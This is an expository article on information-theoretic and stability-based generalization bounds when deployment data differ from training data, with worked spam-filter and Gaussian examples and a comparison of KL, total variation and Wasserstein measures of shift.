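# Information-theoretic and stability bounds on generalization when deployment data differ from training data

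## What a generalization bound promises, and what changes when the data change

A generalization bound is an upper limit on how much worse a trained model does on new data than on the data it learned from. The simplest bounds assume that both sets of data come from the same source. In practice, the sources often differ. For example, a hospital may use a model trained on another hospital's records, or a bank may run last year's fraud detector on this year's payments. A bound for such a case needs an extra term for the distance between the training data and the new data, and most of the difficulty lies in that term.

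Classical bounds depend on how rich the class of available models is, and they hold for every model in the class at once. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* that this can be too restrictive, because a rich class may still contain models that generalize well. Two other families of bound depend on the training procedure instead. Stability bounds use the procedure's sensitivity to a single training example. Information-theoretic bounds use how much information the trained model contains about its training sample, so they also depend on the data distribution.

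### Loss, and an identity with three parts

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on one year's mail and uses it the next year. An example z is a message x together with its label y, spam or legitimate. The loss ℓ(w,z) is 1 if the filter w misclassifies the message and 0 otherwise. P is the distribution that produces the first year's mail, and Q is the distribution that produces the second year's. The average loss under P, written L_P(w), is the expected value of ℓ(w,Z) when Z is drawn from P, which here is the filter's error rate on mail from P. L_Q(w) is defined the same way for Q. Nobody can compute either error rate, because nobody knows P or Q.

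The company has a training sample S of n messages Z₁, …, Zₙ. The theory treats these as independent draws from P. This is already an idealization, because spammers send near-identical texts to thousands of addresses. The training loss L_S(w) is the average of ℓ(w,Zᵢ) over the sample.

A learning algorithm turns the sample S into a model W. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, treat the algorithm as a randomized map. Each possible sample determines a probability distribution over models, and the algorithm returns one draw from it. Training a neural network from random initial weights, with the examples in random order, is one such algorithm. A deterministic algorithm is the special case in which the distribution puts all its probability on one model.

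Everything that follows rests on one line:

L_Q(W) = L_S(W) + [L_P(W) − L_S(W)] + [L_Q(W) − L_P(W)]

The loss under Q is the training loss plus the learning gap plus the shift gap. This holds for every model and every pair of distributions, because the equation only adds and subtracts the same quantities. If the filter misclassifies 1% of its training mail, 3% of fresh mail from the same year and 8% of the next year's mail, then 0.08 = 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05. The last two terms sum to the target gap, 0.07. The shift gap can be negative, for example if the second year's spam is easier to detect than the first's.

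More training data can shrink the learning gap but need not shrink the shift gap, which depends on the sample only through the choice of W. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2022) includes an example that can be calculated exactly. The data are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ², whose mean is m under P and m′ under Q. The model is the sample average, and the loss is the squared distance to a new number. The expected target gap is then 2σ²/n + (m − m′)², where the first term is the learning gap and the second is the shift gap. (The paper prints the difference with its sign reversed.) If σ = 1 and the means are half a unit apart, increasing n from 100 to 10,000 cuts the learning gap from 0.02 to 0.0002 but leaves the shift gap at 0.25.

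### The quantities that appear in the bounds

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) between distributions with densities p and q is the average of ln(p/q) when the data come from P, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Suppose half of all mail is spam under P and a fifth under Q, and ignore everything except the label. Then D(P‖Q) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.223 nats. D(Q‖P) is about 0.193 nats, so the order matters. D(P‖Q) is infinite if P produces some kind of message that Q never does.

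Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, so it never exceeds 1. In the case just described, it is 0.3, the change in the probability of spam.

The mutual information I(W;S) is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the model W and the sample S and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is zero for an algorithm that ignores its data. Xu and Raginsky note that it is at most ln k for an algorithm that chooses among k models, so for one that picks the best of 1,000 candidate filters it is at most 6.9 nats, however large the sample.

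A sub-Gaussian loss has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. A random quantity U is σ-sub-Gaussian if ln E[exp(λ(U − E[U]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every real λ. Any loss between a and b is sub-Gaussian with σ = (b − a)/2, so σ = 1/2 for the spam filter's 0-or-1 loss. The parameter is σ in some papers and σ² in others, and confusing the two noticeably changes a bound.

Uniform stability is the smallest γ such that replacing one training example never changes the trained model's loss at any point by more than γ. If the model is the average of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss is the absolute distance from that average to a new number, replacing one of the 1,000 moves the average by at most 0.001, so γ is at most 0.001. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines its constant β by removing an example. Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so it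 can change the loss by up to 2β.

### The bounds when nothing shifts

For a σ-sub-Gaussian loss, Xu and Raginsky prove that

|E[L_P(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ √(2σ²·I(W;S)/n)

where the expectation runs over both the sample and the algorithm's own randomness. If the model were independent of the sample, its training loss would be an unbiased estimate of its loss under P, and the mutual information limits how far dependence can push the two apart. For the algorithm that picks among 1,000 filters using 10,000 messages, the bound is √(0.5 × 6.9/10,000), or about 0.019. On average, then, the chosen filter's error rate on fresh mail from the same year exceeds its training error by no more than 1.9 percentage points.

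The weakness shows when a deterministic algorithm returns a model with continuous parameters. The sample average is the plainest case: it is an exact function of the data, I(W;S) is infinite, and the bound is empty. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, avoid this by measuring the information about one example at a time:

|E[L_P(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ (1/n)·Σᵢ √(2σ²·I(W;Zᵢ))

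This bound is never worse than the first, because the square root is concave and, for independent examples, the chain rule of mutual information gives Σᵢ I(W;Zᵢ) ≤ I(W;S). For the average of n normal numbers, I(W;Zᵢ) is ½·ln(n/(n − 1)), about 0.005 nats at n = 100, while I(W;S) is infinite. In that example, a bound of this type still falls only like 1/√n, while the true learning gap falls like 1/n. Newer versions condition on a larger pool of examples from which the training set is drawn, which keeps the information finite. Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026) bring many of these versions under one framework in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*.

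The stability bound starts from a symmetry. Swap a training example for a fresh one, z′, and retrain: the new model's loss on z′ has the same distribution as the old model's loss on the example it lost. The average learning gap therefore equals the average change in the loss at z′ when z′ enters the training set, and for a γ-stable algorithm that change is at most γ. Bousquet and Elisseeff then show that one replacement moves the learning gap itself by at most 4β + M/n, where M is the largest possible loss. A standard concentration inequality, due to McDiarmid, turns this into a statement about a single training run. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

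L_P(W) ≤ L_S(W) + 2β + (4nβ + M)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For the bound to vanish at the usual 1/√n rate, β has to shrink like 1/n.

A spam filter's loss is 0 or 1, so β can only be 0 or 1, because replacing one training message either never changes any classification or changes some loss by 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this problem by letting the filter produce a real-valued score and computing the training loss with a margin, so that a message on the correct side of the decision boundary but close to it counts as a partial error. The guarantee still applies to the ordinary error rate. For a support vector machine (a linear classifier, possibly in a transformed space, with a penalty λ on large weights), β is at most κ²/(2λn), where κ limits the size of the inputs. With κ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound adds 0.037 to the training loss when λ = 1, 0.26 when λ = 0.1, and about 2.5 when λ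 = 0.01. The last bound is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1.

Later work improved how the bound depends on stability. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) came within a factor of ln n of the best possible result, and *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed that factor. Up to constants, the new bound on the learning gap is γ·ln(1/δ) + M·√(ln(1/δ)/n). *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) constructs a stable algorithm whose gap is this large with the corresponding probability, so stability and bounded loss alone cannot give a better rate. Both 2026 papers are preprints.

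A bound with a better rate can still give a larger value. With its explicit constants, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's moment bound gives about 0.09 for the λ = 1 filter above, while the 2002 bound gives 0.037. The new bound is smaller when stability is weaker and data are plentiful. At n = 1,000,000 and γ = 0.001, for example, it gives about 0.28, while the 2002 bound gives 2.4, so someone who needs a number should compute both.

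### The average run and the model in hand

Both mutual-information bounds limit the average gap over hypothetical repetitions of drawing a new sample and training again, but the company trains only once. An expected gap of 0.02 could mean a gap of zero in 98% of runs and a gap of 1 in the other 2%. The gap could even be large in every run, because positive and negative gaps cancel in the average. The company therefore needs a bound that holds with high probability for the one model it will deploy.

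*Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density* (2020) describes the three forms of bound found in the literature. An average bound limits the expected gap. A PAC-Bayesian bound ("PAC" stands for probably approximately correct) holds with high probability over the sample and limits the gap averaged over the models that a randomized algorithm might return from that sample. A single-draw bound holds with high probability for the particular model the algorithm returns. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound is a single-draw bound for deterministic algorithms.

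Moving from the average to the single model can be expensive. Xu and Raginsky give a version of their bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, and solving it for the gap gives

|L_P(W) − L_S(W)| ≤ √((8σ²/n)·(I(W;S)/δ + ln(2/δ)))

This bound divides the information by δ, whereas a good high-probability bound depends on δ only through a logarithm. For the 1,000 filters and 10,000 messages, at δ = 0.05, the limit rises from 0.019 to 0.17. Most of that increase comes from the proof method, since applying Hoeffding's inequality to each filter and adding up the failure probabilities gives a limit of 0.023 for all 1,000 at the same δ. This cruder argument works because the list of filters is finite and known in advance. Mutual information is useful when no such list exists.

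The single-example refinement does not extend to PAC-Bayesian bounds, single-draw bounds, or bounds on the expected squared gap. *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2022) proves that none of these can depend only on the information in single examples. This is expected because of the cancellation described above. A model can be independent of each example taken alone, which forces the signed average to zero, and still fit the whole sample far too well in some runs and too badly in others. Bounds that use pairs of examples do exist.

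### Three ways for mail to change

The joint distribution of messages x and labels y can be factored as p(x)p(y | x) or as p(y)p(x | y). Distribution shifts are usually named for the factor that changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Suppose the filter misclassifies 2% of English mail and 30% of Spanish mail, and the Spanish share grows from 5% to 25% because the company opens an office in Madrid. A given message is as likely to be spam as before, but the filter's error rate rises from 3.4% to 9%.

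Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of messages within each label stays the same. This changes the probability that a given message is spam. If a phrase is four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, a message containing it has a 50% chance of being spam when 20% of all mail is spam, and an 80% chance when half of all mail is spam. Because the change follows a known rule, label shift is easier to correct than an arbitrary change.

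Concept shift is a change in the probability of the label given the input. It is troublesome when the inputs stay the same. For example, employees who used to welcome a newsletter may start marking it as spam. The messages are identical from one year to the next, so nobody can detect the change without fresh labels.

Whether a shift is a covariate shift or a concept shift can depend on which variables the data include. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues mention that people in high-altitude cities have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level. If a diagnostic model trained at sea level is used in such a city, the change may be a covariate shift if the model's inputs include altitude. If the records omit altitude, the same oxygen reading corresponds to a different probability of disease than it did at sea level, so the change is a concept shift.

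### The order of work

The first step in producing a bound for Q is to choose its form. The company will train its filter once and run it for a year, so it needs a high-probability bound for a single model. An average bound can at most help it choose the algorithm.

The next choice is how to measure the shift. In the information-theoretic bounds, the natural candidate is D(P‖Q), which adds to the mutual information under the square root, but it is useless if it is infinite or nobody can estimate it. The choice depends on the loss, the type of shift expected, and whether the company has labelled mail from the new year, unlabelled mail, or none.

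The third step is to bound each term. The company can calculate the training loss directly. It can bound the dependence term using the algorithm's stability or its mutual information with the sample. If the company can spare 2,000 labelled messages from the first year and keep them out of training, it can skip the dependence term, because at 95% confidence the average loss on those messages falls short of L_P(W) by at most 0.027. Those messages provide no evidence about Q. Bounding the shift term requires evidence from the new conditions or an assumption the company is prepared to defend. If the bounds on two terms each have a 5% chance of failing, their sum holds with 90% confidence.

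The last step is to compare the result with what is true of every model and with what the use requires. Suppose the filter with λ = 1 has a margin loss of 0.02 on its training mail. The stability bound raises that to 0.057. If the company can tolerate an error rate of 10%, the shift term must be below 0.043.

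## Deriving the bound with mutual information and KL divergence

When training and deployment data have the same distribution, mutual information alone bounds the average generalization gap. A similar argument bounds the gap on the target distribution, with the KL divergence D(P‖Q) added to the mutual information. *Information-theoretic analysis for transfer learning* (2020) presented this result, and Wu and colleagues extended it in 2022. The latest version is in *On the Generalization for Transfer Learning* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2024).

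### The derivation

The model W and a training example Zᵢ are dependent because the algorithm used Zᵢ to produce W. We call their joint distribution J. The expected loss under J is the expected training loss on example i, and averaging it over all n examples gives E[L_S(W)].

Let F be the joint distribution of the model W, with its distribution unchanged, and a fresh example from Q that is independent of W and replaces Zᵢ. The expected loss under F is E[L_Q(W)], so the expected target gap is the average over i of E_F[ℓ] − E_J[ℓ]. To bound this gap, it is enough to limit how much the expected loss can differ between J and F.

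The Donsker–Varadhan formula does this by expressing the KL divergence as a maximum over functions f of the model and the example:

D(J‖F) = sup_f { E_J[f] − ln E_F[e^f] }

Multiplying the density of F by e^f and rescaling the result to integrate to 1 gives a distribution G. Then D(J‖F) − E_J[f] + ln E_F[e^f] equals D(J‖G), which is never negative, so no f can give more than D(J‖F). f attains this maximum when it is the logarithm of the ratio of J's density to F's, because D(J‖G) is then zero. Any other f gives a lower bound on D(J‖F).

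Choose f = −tℓ for some t > 0, and add t·E_F[ℓ] to both sides. The formula becomes

t·(E_F[ℓ] − E_J[ℓ]) ≤ D(J‖F) + ln E_F[exp(−t(ℓ − E_F[ℓ]))]

If the loss is σ-sub-Gaussian under F, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

E_F[ℓ] − E_J[ℓ] ≤ D(J‖F)/t + tσ²/2

Decreasing t increases the divergence term but decreases the term for fluctuations in the loss. The best choice is t = √(2·D(J‖F))/σ, which makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of √(2σ²·D(J‖F)). Setting f = +tℓ gives the same bound on the difference with the opposite sign.

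It remains to calculate D(J‖F). The density of J is p(w,z) and the density of F is p(w)q(z), so their ratio factors:

p(w,z)/(p(w)q(z)) = [p(w,z)/(p(w)p(z))] · [p(z)/q(z)]

Taking logarithms and averaging under J gives D(J‖F) = I(W;Zᵢ) + D(P‖Q). This is an exact equality. Averaging over the training examples gives the bound of Wu and colleagues:

|E[L_Q(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ (1/n)·Σᵢ √(2σ²·(I(W;Zᵢ) + D(P‖Q)))

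A slightly looser form replaces the average with √(2σ²·(I(W;S)/n + D(P‖Q))). If P = Q, that is Xu and Raginsky's bound.

In the spam filter example of covariate shift, the Spanish share of the mail grows from 5% to 25% and nothing else changes, so D(P‖Q) = 0.95·ln(0.95/0.75) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0.25), or about 0.144 nats. If the algorithm picks one of 1,000 filters using 10,000 messages, I(W;S)/n is at most 0.0007, and the bound is √(0.5 × 0.1448), or about 0.269. Almost all of this comes from the shift, so more mail from the first year would hardly reduce it. The true shift gap is only 0.056.

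The sub-Gaussian condition applies to F, in which the example comes from Q. For an unbounded loss, this is an assumption about the deployment data that the training sample cannot confirm.

The derivation puts P first in D(P‖Q) because the training examples come from P. The divergence can therefore stay finite when the deployment data include a kind of message that never occurs under P. If the first year's mail had contained no Spanish, D(P‖Q) would be ln(1/0.75), or about 0.29 nats.

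### How loose the bound is for a Gaussian mean

The exact target gap is already known for the sample average of normal data, so this example shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose the variance is 1, the training and target means are a distance d apart, and the loss is squared distance.

This loss is not sub-Gaussian. Under F, the difference between the model and the new number is normal with variance s² = 1 + 1/n and a mean of size d. Its square has a heavy upper tail, and E_F[e^{tℓ}] is infinite once t reaches 1/(2s²). The lower tail is much lighter, because a squared distance cannot fall below zero. For every t > 0,

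ln E_F[exp(−t(ℓ − E_F[ℓ]))] ≤ (t²/2)·(2s⁴ + 4s²d²)

(The paper prints this inequality with the opposite sign in the exponent, which makes it false.) The one-sided inequality is enough to bound E[L_Q(W) − L_S(W)] from above, because that derivation used f = −tℓ, which involves only the lower tail. The bound therefore holds with σ² = 2s⁴ + 4s²d², but it does not limit how far the training loss could exceed the loss under Q.

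With d = 0.5 and n = 100, σ² is 3.05, the mutual information with one example is 0.005 nats, and the KL divergence is d²/2 = 0.125 nats. The bound is √(2 × 3.05 × 0.130), about 0.89, while the true target gap is 2/n + d² = 0.27. As n grows, the true gap approaches 0.25 and the bound approaches √0.75, about 0.87.

The ratio between the bound and the true gap depends on the size of the shift. With unlimited source data, the figures are:

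| Distance d between the means | KL divergence (nats) | True gap | Bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8.5 | 2.1 |

The bound is loosest relative to the true gap when the shift is small. The true gap is d², while the bound is √(2d² + 4d⁴), which is close to 1.4d for small d. The bound is loose here because the derivation does not use the fact that the sample average lies near the minimum of the loss under P, where a small shift changes the loss only to second order.

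For some other losses, the square-root bound is exact. Suppose the loss is the new number z, whatever the model. This loss is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, and raising the mean by d raises the expected loss by d. The bound is √(2·d²/2) = d, which equals the true gap. So no smaller function of σ and D(P‖Q) can hold for every sub-Gaussian loss, and a better bound needs further assumptions.

### The 2-nat threshold

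For a loss between 0 and 1, 2σ² = 1/2. If the mutual information is negligible, the limit on the target gap is

√(D(P‖Q)/2)

This reaches 1 when the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, and the bound is vacuous at or above that threshold. A training loss above zero lowers the threshold. For example, a training loss of 0.02 lowers it to 2 × 0.98², or about 1.92 nats.

A KL divergence of 2 nats can come from a large shift in one feature or small shifts in many. The mean of a single normal feature with variance 1 has to move by two standard deviations to produce it. The KL divergences of independent features add up, so 100 such features whose means each move by a fifth of a standard deviation also produce 2 nats. The model's loss may depend on only three of these features. As Wu and colleagues note, the KL divergence depends only on the data distributions, not on the loss or the available models.

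A useful guarantee needs a divergence far below the threshold. To keep the limit at 0.1, D(P‖Q) can be at most 0.02 nats, and shifting a single feature by a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to reach that. To keep the limit at 0.05, the divergence can be at most 0.005 nats.

### One root or two

The Donsker–Varadhan argument also works for the shift gap alone. Fix a model w and compare P with Q directly, using the loss of w as the function. If that loss is σ-sub-Gaussian under Q, then

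L_Q(w) − L_P(w) ≤ √(2σ²·D(P‖Q))

Adding Xu and Raginsky's bound on the learning gap gives a limit with two separate roots:

E[L_Q(W) − L_S(W)] ≤ √(2σ²·I(W;S)/n) + √(2σ²·D(P‖Q))

If σ is the same throughout, the single root is never larger than the sum of the two roots, because √(a + b) ≤ √a + √b. The sum is at most 41% larger, and reaches that limit only when the two terms are equal. For the 1,000 filters and the growing share of Spanish mail, the single root is 0.269 and the sum is 0.287. If the loss fluctuates much less under P than under Q, the learning-gap root can use a smaller σ, which may make the sum smaller than the single root.

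The main advantage of the split is that the shift limit holds for every model, including the one the company deploys, whereas the single root limits only an average over repeated training runs. With the split, the company can replace the mutual-information root with any high-probability bound on the learning gap. For the 1,000 filters, adding the Hoeffding limit of 0.023 to the shift limit of 0.268 gives a bound of 0.291 for the trained filter, with 95% confidence. This single-run bound is only about 0.02 larger than the average bound.

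The split also allows the KL divergence to be taken in either direction. Exchanging P and Q in the argument gives a bound with D(Q‖P) if the loss is sub-Gaussian under P. For a loss between 0 and 1, both bounds hold, so the company can use the smaller divergence. This choice isn't available for the single-root bound, because its divergence comes from comparing J with F.

The stability bound, which left the company 0.043 for the shift, can also be written in the split form. This requires √(D(P‖Q)/2) ≤ 0.043, so D(P‖Q) can be at most 0.0037 nats. If only the mix of languages changes, this limit allows the Spanish share to rise from 5% to about 7%. With error rates of 30% on Spanish mail and 2% on the rest, the share would have to reach about 20% before the true shift gap was 0.043. The company could find this out only by testing the filter on Spanish mail.

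Wu and colleagues use the same inequality to split the square root in their analysis of the Gibbs algorithm, which draws a model at random, giving more weight to models with low training loss.

### Training on a mix of old and new data

The company may have some labelled mail from the new year. Suppose it has n_P examples from P and n_Q examples from Q, and trains on a weighted average of the two losses:

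L_α(w) = α·(average loss on the n_Q target examples) + (1 − α)·(average loss on the n_P source examples)

The company chooses the weight α between 0 and 1. If α equals the share of target examples in the sample, every example counts equally. A larger α gives each target example more weight than each source example.

The derivation applies to each example separately. A source example Zᵢ contributes I(W;Zᵢ) + D(P‖Q), as before. A target example Z′ⱼ already comes from Q, so it contributes only I(W;Z′ⱼ). The bound for the mix is

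|E[L_Q(W) − L_α(W)]| ≤ (α/n_Q)·Σⱼ √(2σ²·I(W;Z′ⱼ)) + ((1 − α)/n_P)·Σᵢ √(2σ²·(I(W;Zᵢ) + D(P‖Q)))

As both samples grow, the mutual information normally goes to zero and the shift term, (1 − α)·√(2σ²·D(P‖Q)), remains. A weight of 0.5 on the new data halves this term, even if the new data are a small part of the sample.

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 training messages come from the new year, and the algorithm again picks one of 1,000 filters. The mutual information with either part of the sample is at most ln 1,000, so the bound is at most 0.083α + 0.269(1 − α). This is 0.26 when every message counts equally (α = 0.05), 0.18 at α = 0.5 and 0.083 at α = 1. The expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at α = 0 or α = 1. The minimum is at α = 0, where only the old mail counts, only if the company has fewer than 48 new messages.

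That calculation is too crude to choose α. It uses the same limit on the mutual information for every weight, although a model that relies on 500 examples normally depends more on each of them than one that relies on 10,000. It also bounds only the gap, while the company wants a low L_Q(W), which is the weighted training loss plus the gap. Wu and colleagues point out that minimizing the bound over α is difficult because the trained model depends on α. They suggest letting α approach 1 as the target sample grows, setting it to the target share when target data are scarce, and tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

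The divergence term appears partly because L_α includes losses on source data. If the company compares L_Q(W) only with the training loss on the new messages, the same proof gives a bound of (1/n_Q)·Σⱼ √(2σ²·I(W;Z′ⱼ)), with no divergence term, even if most of the training data came from P. Bu, Aminian and colleagues measure the gap this way in *Characterizing and Understanding the Generalization Error of Transfer Learning with Gibbs Algorithm* and derive an exact expression for it when the Gibbs algorithm is used.

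### Comparison with the best available model

A bound on the target gap limits the filter's error rate, but a high error rate may only mean that the new mail is hard to classify. The excess risk, L_Q(W) − L_Q(w*), measures how much higher the filter's expected loss is than that of w*, the model in the available class with the lowest expected loss under Q.

For an algorithm that minimizes L_α, the excess risk splits into three differences:

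L_Q(W) − L_Q(w*) = [L_Q(W) − L_α(W)] + [L_α(W) − L_α(w*)] + [L_α(w*) − L_Q(w*)]

The bound for the mix already limits the expected value of L_Q(W) − L_α(W). The difference L_α(W) − L_α(w*) is at most zero, because W minimizes L_α. The model w* does not depend on the sample, so the expected value of L_α(w*) − L_Q(w*) is (1 − α)·(L_P(w*) − L_Q(w*)). Wu and colleagues limit this with a discrepancy, the largest shift gap of any model in the class:

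disc(P,Q) = sup_w |L_P(w) − L_Q(w)|

The expected excess risk is then at most the bound for the mix plus (1 − α)·disc(P,Q). With no target data, α = 0 and the bound includes the full discrepancy. The excess-risk bound in *Information-theoretic analysis for transfer learning* differs in that it holds with high probability for large n and includes an extra error term ε.

The discrepancy is hard to evaluate and can be infinite. In the Gaussian example, the difference (w − m)² − (w − m′)² grows without limit as w moves away from the two means, so the bound is uninformative even though the true excess risk is only 1/n + d².

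However, the derivation needs the shift gap only at w*, so taking the supremum makes the bound looser than necessary. In the Gaussian example, L_P(w*) − L_Q(w*) is d². With d = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound on the excess risk is then 0.89 + 0.25 = 1.14, which is finite but more than four times the true value of 0.26. For a loss between 0 and 1, the shift gap at w* is at most √(D(P‖Q)/2). If α = 0 and the dependence term is negligible, the excess risk is then at most √(2·D(P‖Q)), which reaches 1 when D(P‖Q) is 0.5 nats.

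### Faster rates under the central condition

For a model that minimizes the training loss, I(W;Zᵢ) is often of order 1/n. Under the square root, it contributes a term of order 1/√n when there is no shift, although the true excess risk may fall like 1/n. Wu and colleagues remove the root by replacing the loss with its difference from the loss of the best model:

r(w,z) = ℓ(w,z) − ℓ(w*,z)

The expected value of r under F is the expected excess risk. The (η,c)-central condition, with η > 0 and 0 < c ≤ 1, requires that

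ln E_F[e^{−ηr}] ≤ −cη·E_F[r]

This condition limits how often, and by how much, the trained model can do better than w* on a deployment example. It becomes stricter when the expected excess risk is large.

The proof again starts from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, now with f = −ηr:

I(W;Zᵢ) + D(P‖Q) ≥ −η·E_J[r] − ln E_F[e^{−ηr}] ≥ −η·E_J[r] + cη·E_F[r]

Solving for E_F[r] and averaging over the training examples gives, for source data only,

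E[L_Q(W) − L_Q(w*)] ≤ (1/(cηn))·Σᵢ (I(W;Zᵢ) + D(P‖Q)) + (1/c)·E[L_S(W) − L_S(w*)]

If the algorithm minimizes the training loss, L_S(W) − L_S(w*) is at most zero and can be dropped. Otherwise it stays in the bound.

The square root disappears because η is fixed. In the earlier derivation, the fluctuations of the loss contributed a term tσ²/2, so t had to shrink along with the divergence. Here, the central condition bounds the fluctuations by a multiple of the excess risk, and that multiple moves to the left-hand side. The discrepancy also disappears, because r already includes the comparison with w*.

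Only the dependence term shrinks with more data. If I(W;Zᵢ) is of order 1/n, its contribution now falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n. The divergence enters as D(P‖Q) instead of its square root, which helps when the shift is small, but it does not fall with n. In the Gaussian example, the true excess risk is 1/n + d² = 1/n + 2·D(P‖Q), so the divergence term could not fall with n. A model trained only on source data converges to the best model for P, which stays a fixed distance from the best model for Q.

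For large n, the Gaussian example satisfies the central condition with η = 1/4 and c = 1/2, the values Wu and colleagues use. At n = 100, c must be just below 1/2. With d = 0.5, the bound is then about 0.52 with the negative training term and about 1.04 without it. The true excess risk is 0.26.

The remaining factor of two comes from the choice of η. With η = 0.45, the condition holds with c just below 0.1, and the bound falls to 0.29. The Donsker–Varadhan formula holds with equality when f is the log-ratio of the two densities. For normal data with variance 1, that log-ratio is −r/2, apart from terms of order 1/n, so the bound approaches the true value as η approaches 1/2. The loss without the subtraction does not have this form, which explains much of why the earlier bound is loose.

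For a classifier, the central condition follows from a Bernstein condition, which requires E_F[r²] ≤ B·E_F[r] for some constant B. With two classes and a loss of 0 or 1, E_F[r²] is the probability that the trained filter and the best filter disagree on a deployment message. If they disagree on 10% of messages and the excess risk is 1%, the Bernstein condition holds with B = 10. The central condition then holds with c = 1/2 and η = 1/(2B(e − 2)). If the trained filter minimizes the training loss, its excess risk is therefore at most about 2.87·B times the sum of the average mutual information and the divergence.

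If we ignore the mutual information, the fast bound is smaller than the square-root limit √(2·D(P‖Q)) only when D(P‖Q) is below about 0.24/B² nats. This threshold is about 0.24 nats for B = 1 and 0.0024 nats for B = 10. The company cannot calculate B without knowing Q and the best filter for it, so it has to assume a value to use the fast bound.

Weaker versions of the condition give intermediate rates. If E_F[r²] ≤ B·(E_F[r])^γ for some γ between 0 and 1, the bound contains (I(W;Zᵢ) + D(P‖Q)) raised to the power 1/(2 − γ). The exponent is 1 when γ = 1. Every bounded loss satisfies the condition with γ = 0, which gives a square root.

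## Choosing how to measure the shift

The KL divergence is convenient because it adds exactly to the mutual information, but it can greatly overstate how much a shift changes the loss. When the Spanish share of the mail grows from 5% to 25%, D(P‖Q) limits the shift gap to 0.268. But only a fifth of the mail has changed, so a filter's error rate cannot change by more than 0.2. In other cases, the KL divergence is infinite and gives no limit.

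Other measures avoid some of these problems but require different assumptions about the loss. Each bounds |L_Q(w) − L_P(w)| for a single model w, so it can replace the KL term in the split form of the bound.

### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

If the loss lies between a and b, then

|L_Q(w) − L_P(w)| ≤ (b − a)·TV(P,Q)

The proof pairs each draw from P with a draw from Q, using the pairing that makes the two differ least often. Under this pairing, they differ with probability TV(P,Q), as Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018) state in *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization*. Identical draws have the same loss, and different draws have losses at most b − a apart, so the expected losses under P and Q differ by at most (b − a)·TV(P,Q). No smaller bound holds for every loss between a and b, because a loss that equals b on the event whose probability differs most between P and Q, and a everywhere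 else, reaches this bound exactly.

The total variation distance is never infinite, so it gives a usable bound in a case where, as Wu and colleagues point out, the KL bound fails. If the input determines the label and the rule connecting them changes, P produces pairs of inputs and labels that Q never does. For example, when a newsletter makes up 3% of the mail and its label changes from always legitimate to always spam, the KL divergence is infinite in both directions. The total variation distance is 0.03, so no filter's error rate changes by more than three percentage points.

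However, total variation ignores how far apart two examples are. Suppose the training temperatures are recorded to one decimal place, and a new sensor adds 0.01 degrees to every reading in deployment. No reading occurs under both distributions, so TV(P,Q) is 1.

The Wasserstein distance W₁(P,Q) is only 0.01 here. It is the smallest average distance between paired draws. A loss is L-Lipschitz if moving an example by one unit changes the loss by at most L, and for such a loss the pairing argument gives

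|L_Q(w) − L_P(w)| ≤ L·W₁(P,Q)

If the loss changes by at most 2 per degree, the new sensor changes the average loss by at most 0.02.

This limit depends on the choice of distance. With ordinary distance, no finite L exists for a classifier with a loss of 0 or 1, because an arbitrarily small step across the decision boundary can change the loss by 1. Instead, one can set the distance between any two different examples to 1. *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Wasserstein Distance* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and colleagues, 2021) notes that a loss between a and b is then (b − a)-Lipschitz and that W₁ equals the total variation distance.

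The Wasserstein bound also does not account for any maximum value of the loss. Moving 1% of the examples by 1,000 units contributes 10 to the distance, but if the loss always lies between 0 and 1, it can change the average loss by at most 0.01.

For some deployment distributions Q, the Wasserstein bound is never larger than the KL bound. Wu and colleagues use a transportation-cost inequality, which requires W₁(P,Q) ≤ √(2c·D(P‖Q)) for every distribution P and some constant c that depends on Q. A normal distribution with variance 1 satisfies this with c = 1, and both sides equal d when P is the same distribution with its mean shifted by d. Because the inequality is a condition on Q, source data alone are not enough to verify it.

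### Measures built from density ratios

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their densities. It takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it under Q:

D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[f(p/q)]

If P puts mass where Q has none, the definition includes an extra term, which may be infinite. The KL divergence is the f-divergence with f(x) = x·ln x. Three others are common in generalization bounds:

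- The chi-squared divergence χ²(P‖Q) is the average of (p/q − 1)² under Q.
- The squared Hellinger distance H²(P,Q) is the sum or integral of (√p − √q)². Some papers halve it.
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence JS(P,Q) is the average of D(P‖M) and D(Q‖M), where M is the equal mixture of P and Q.

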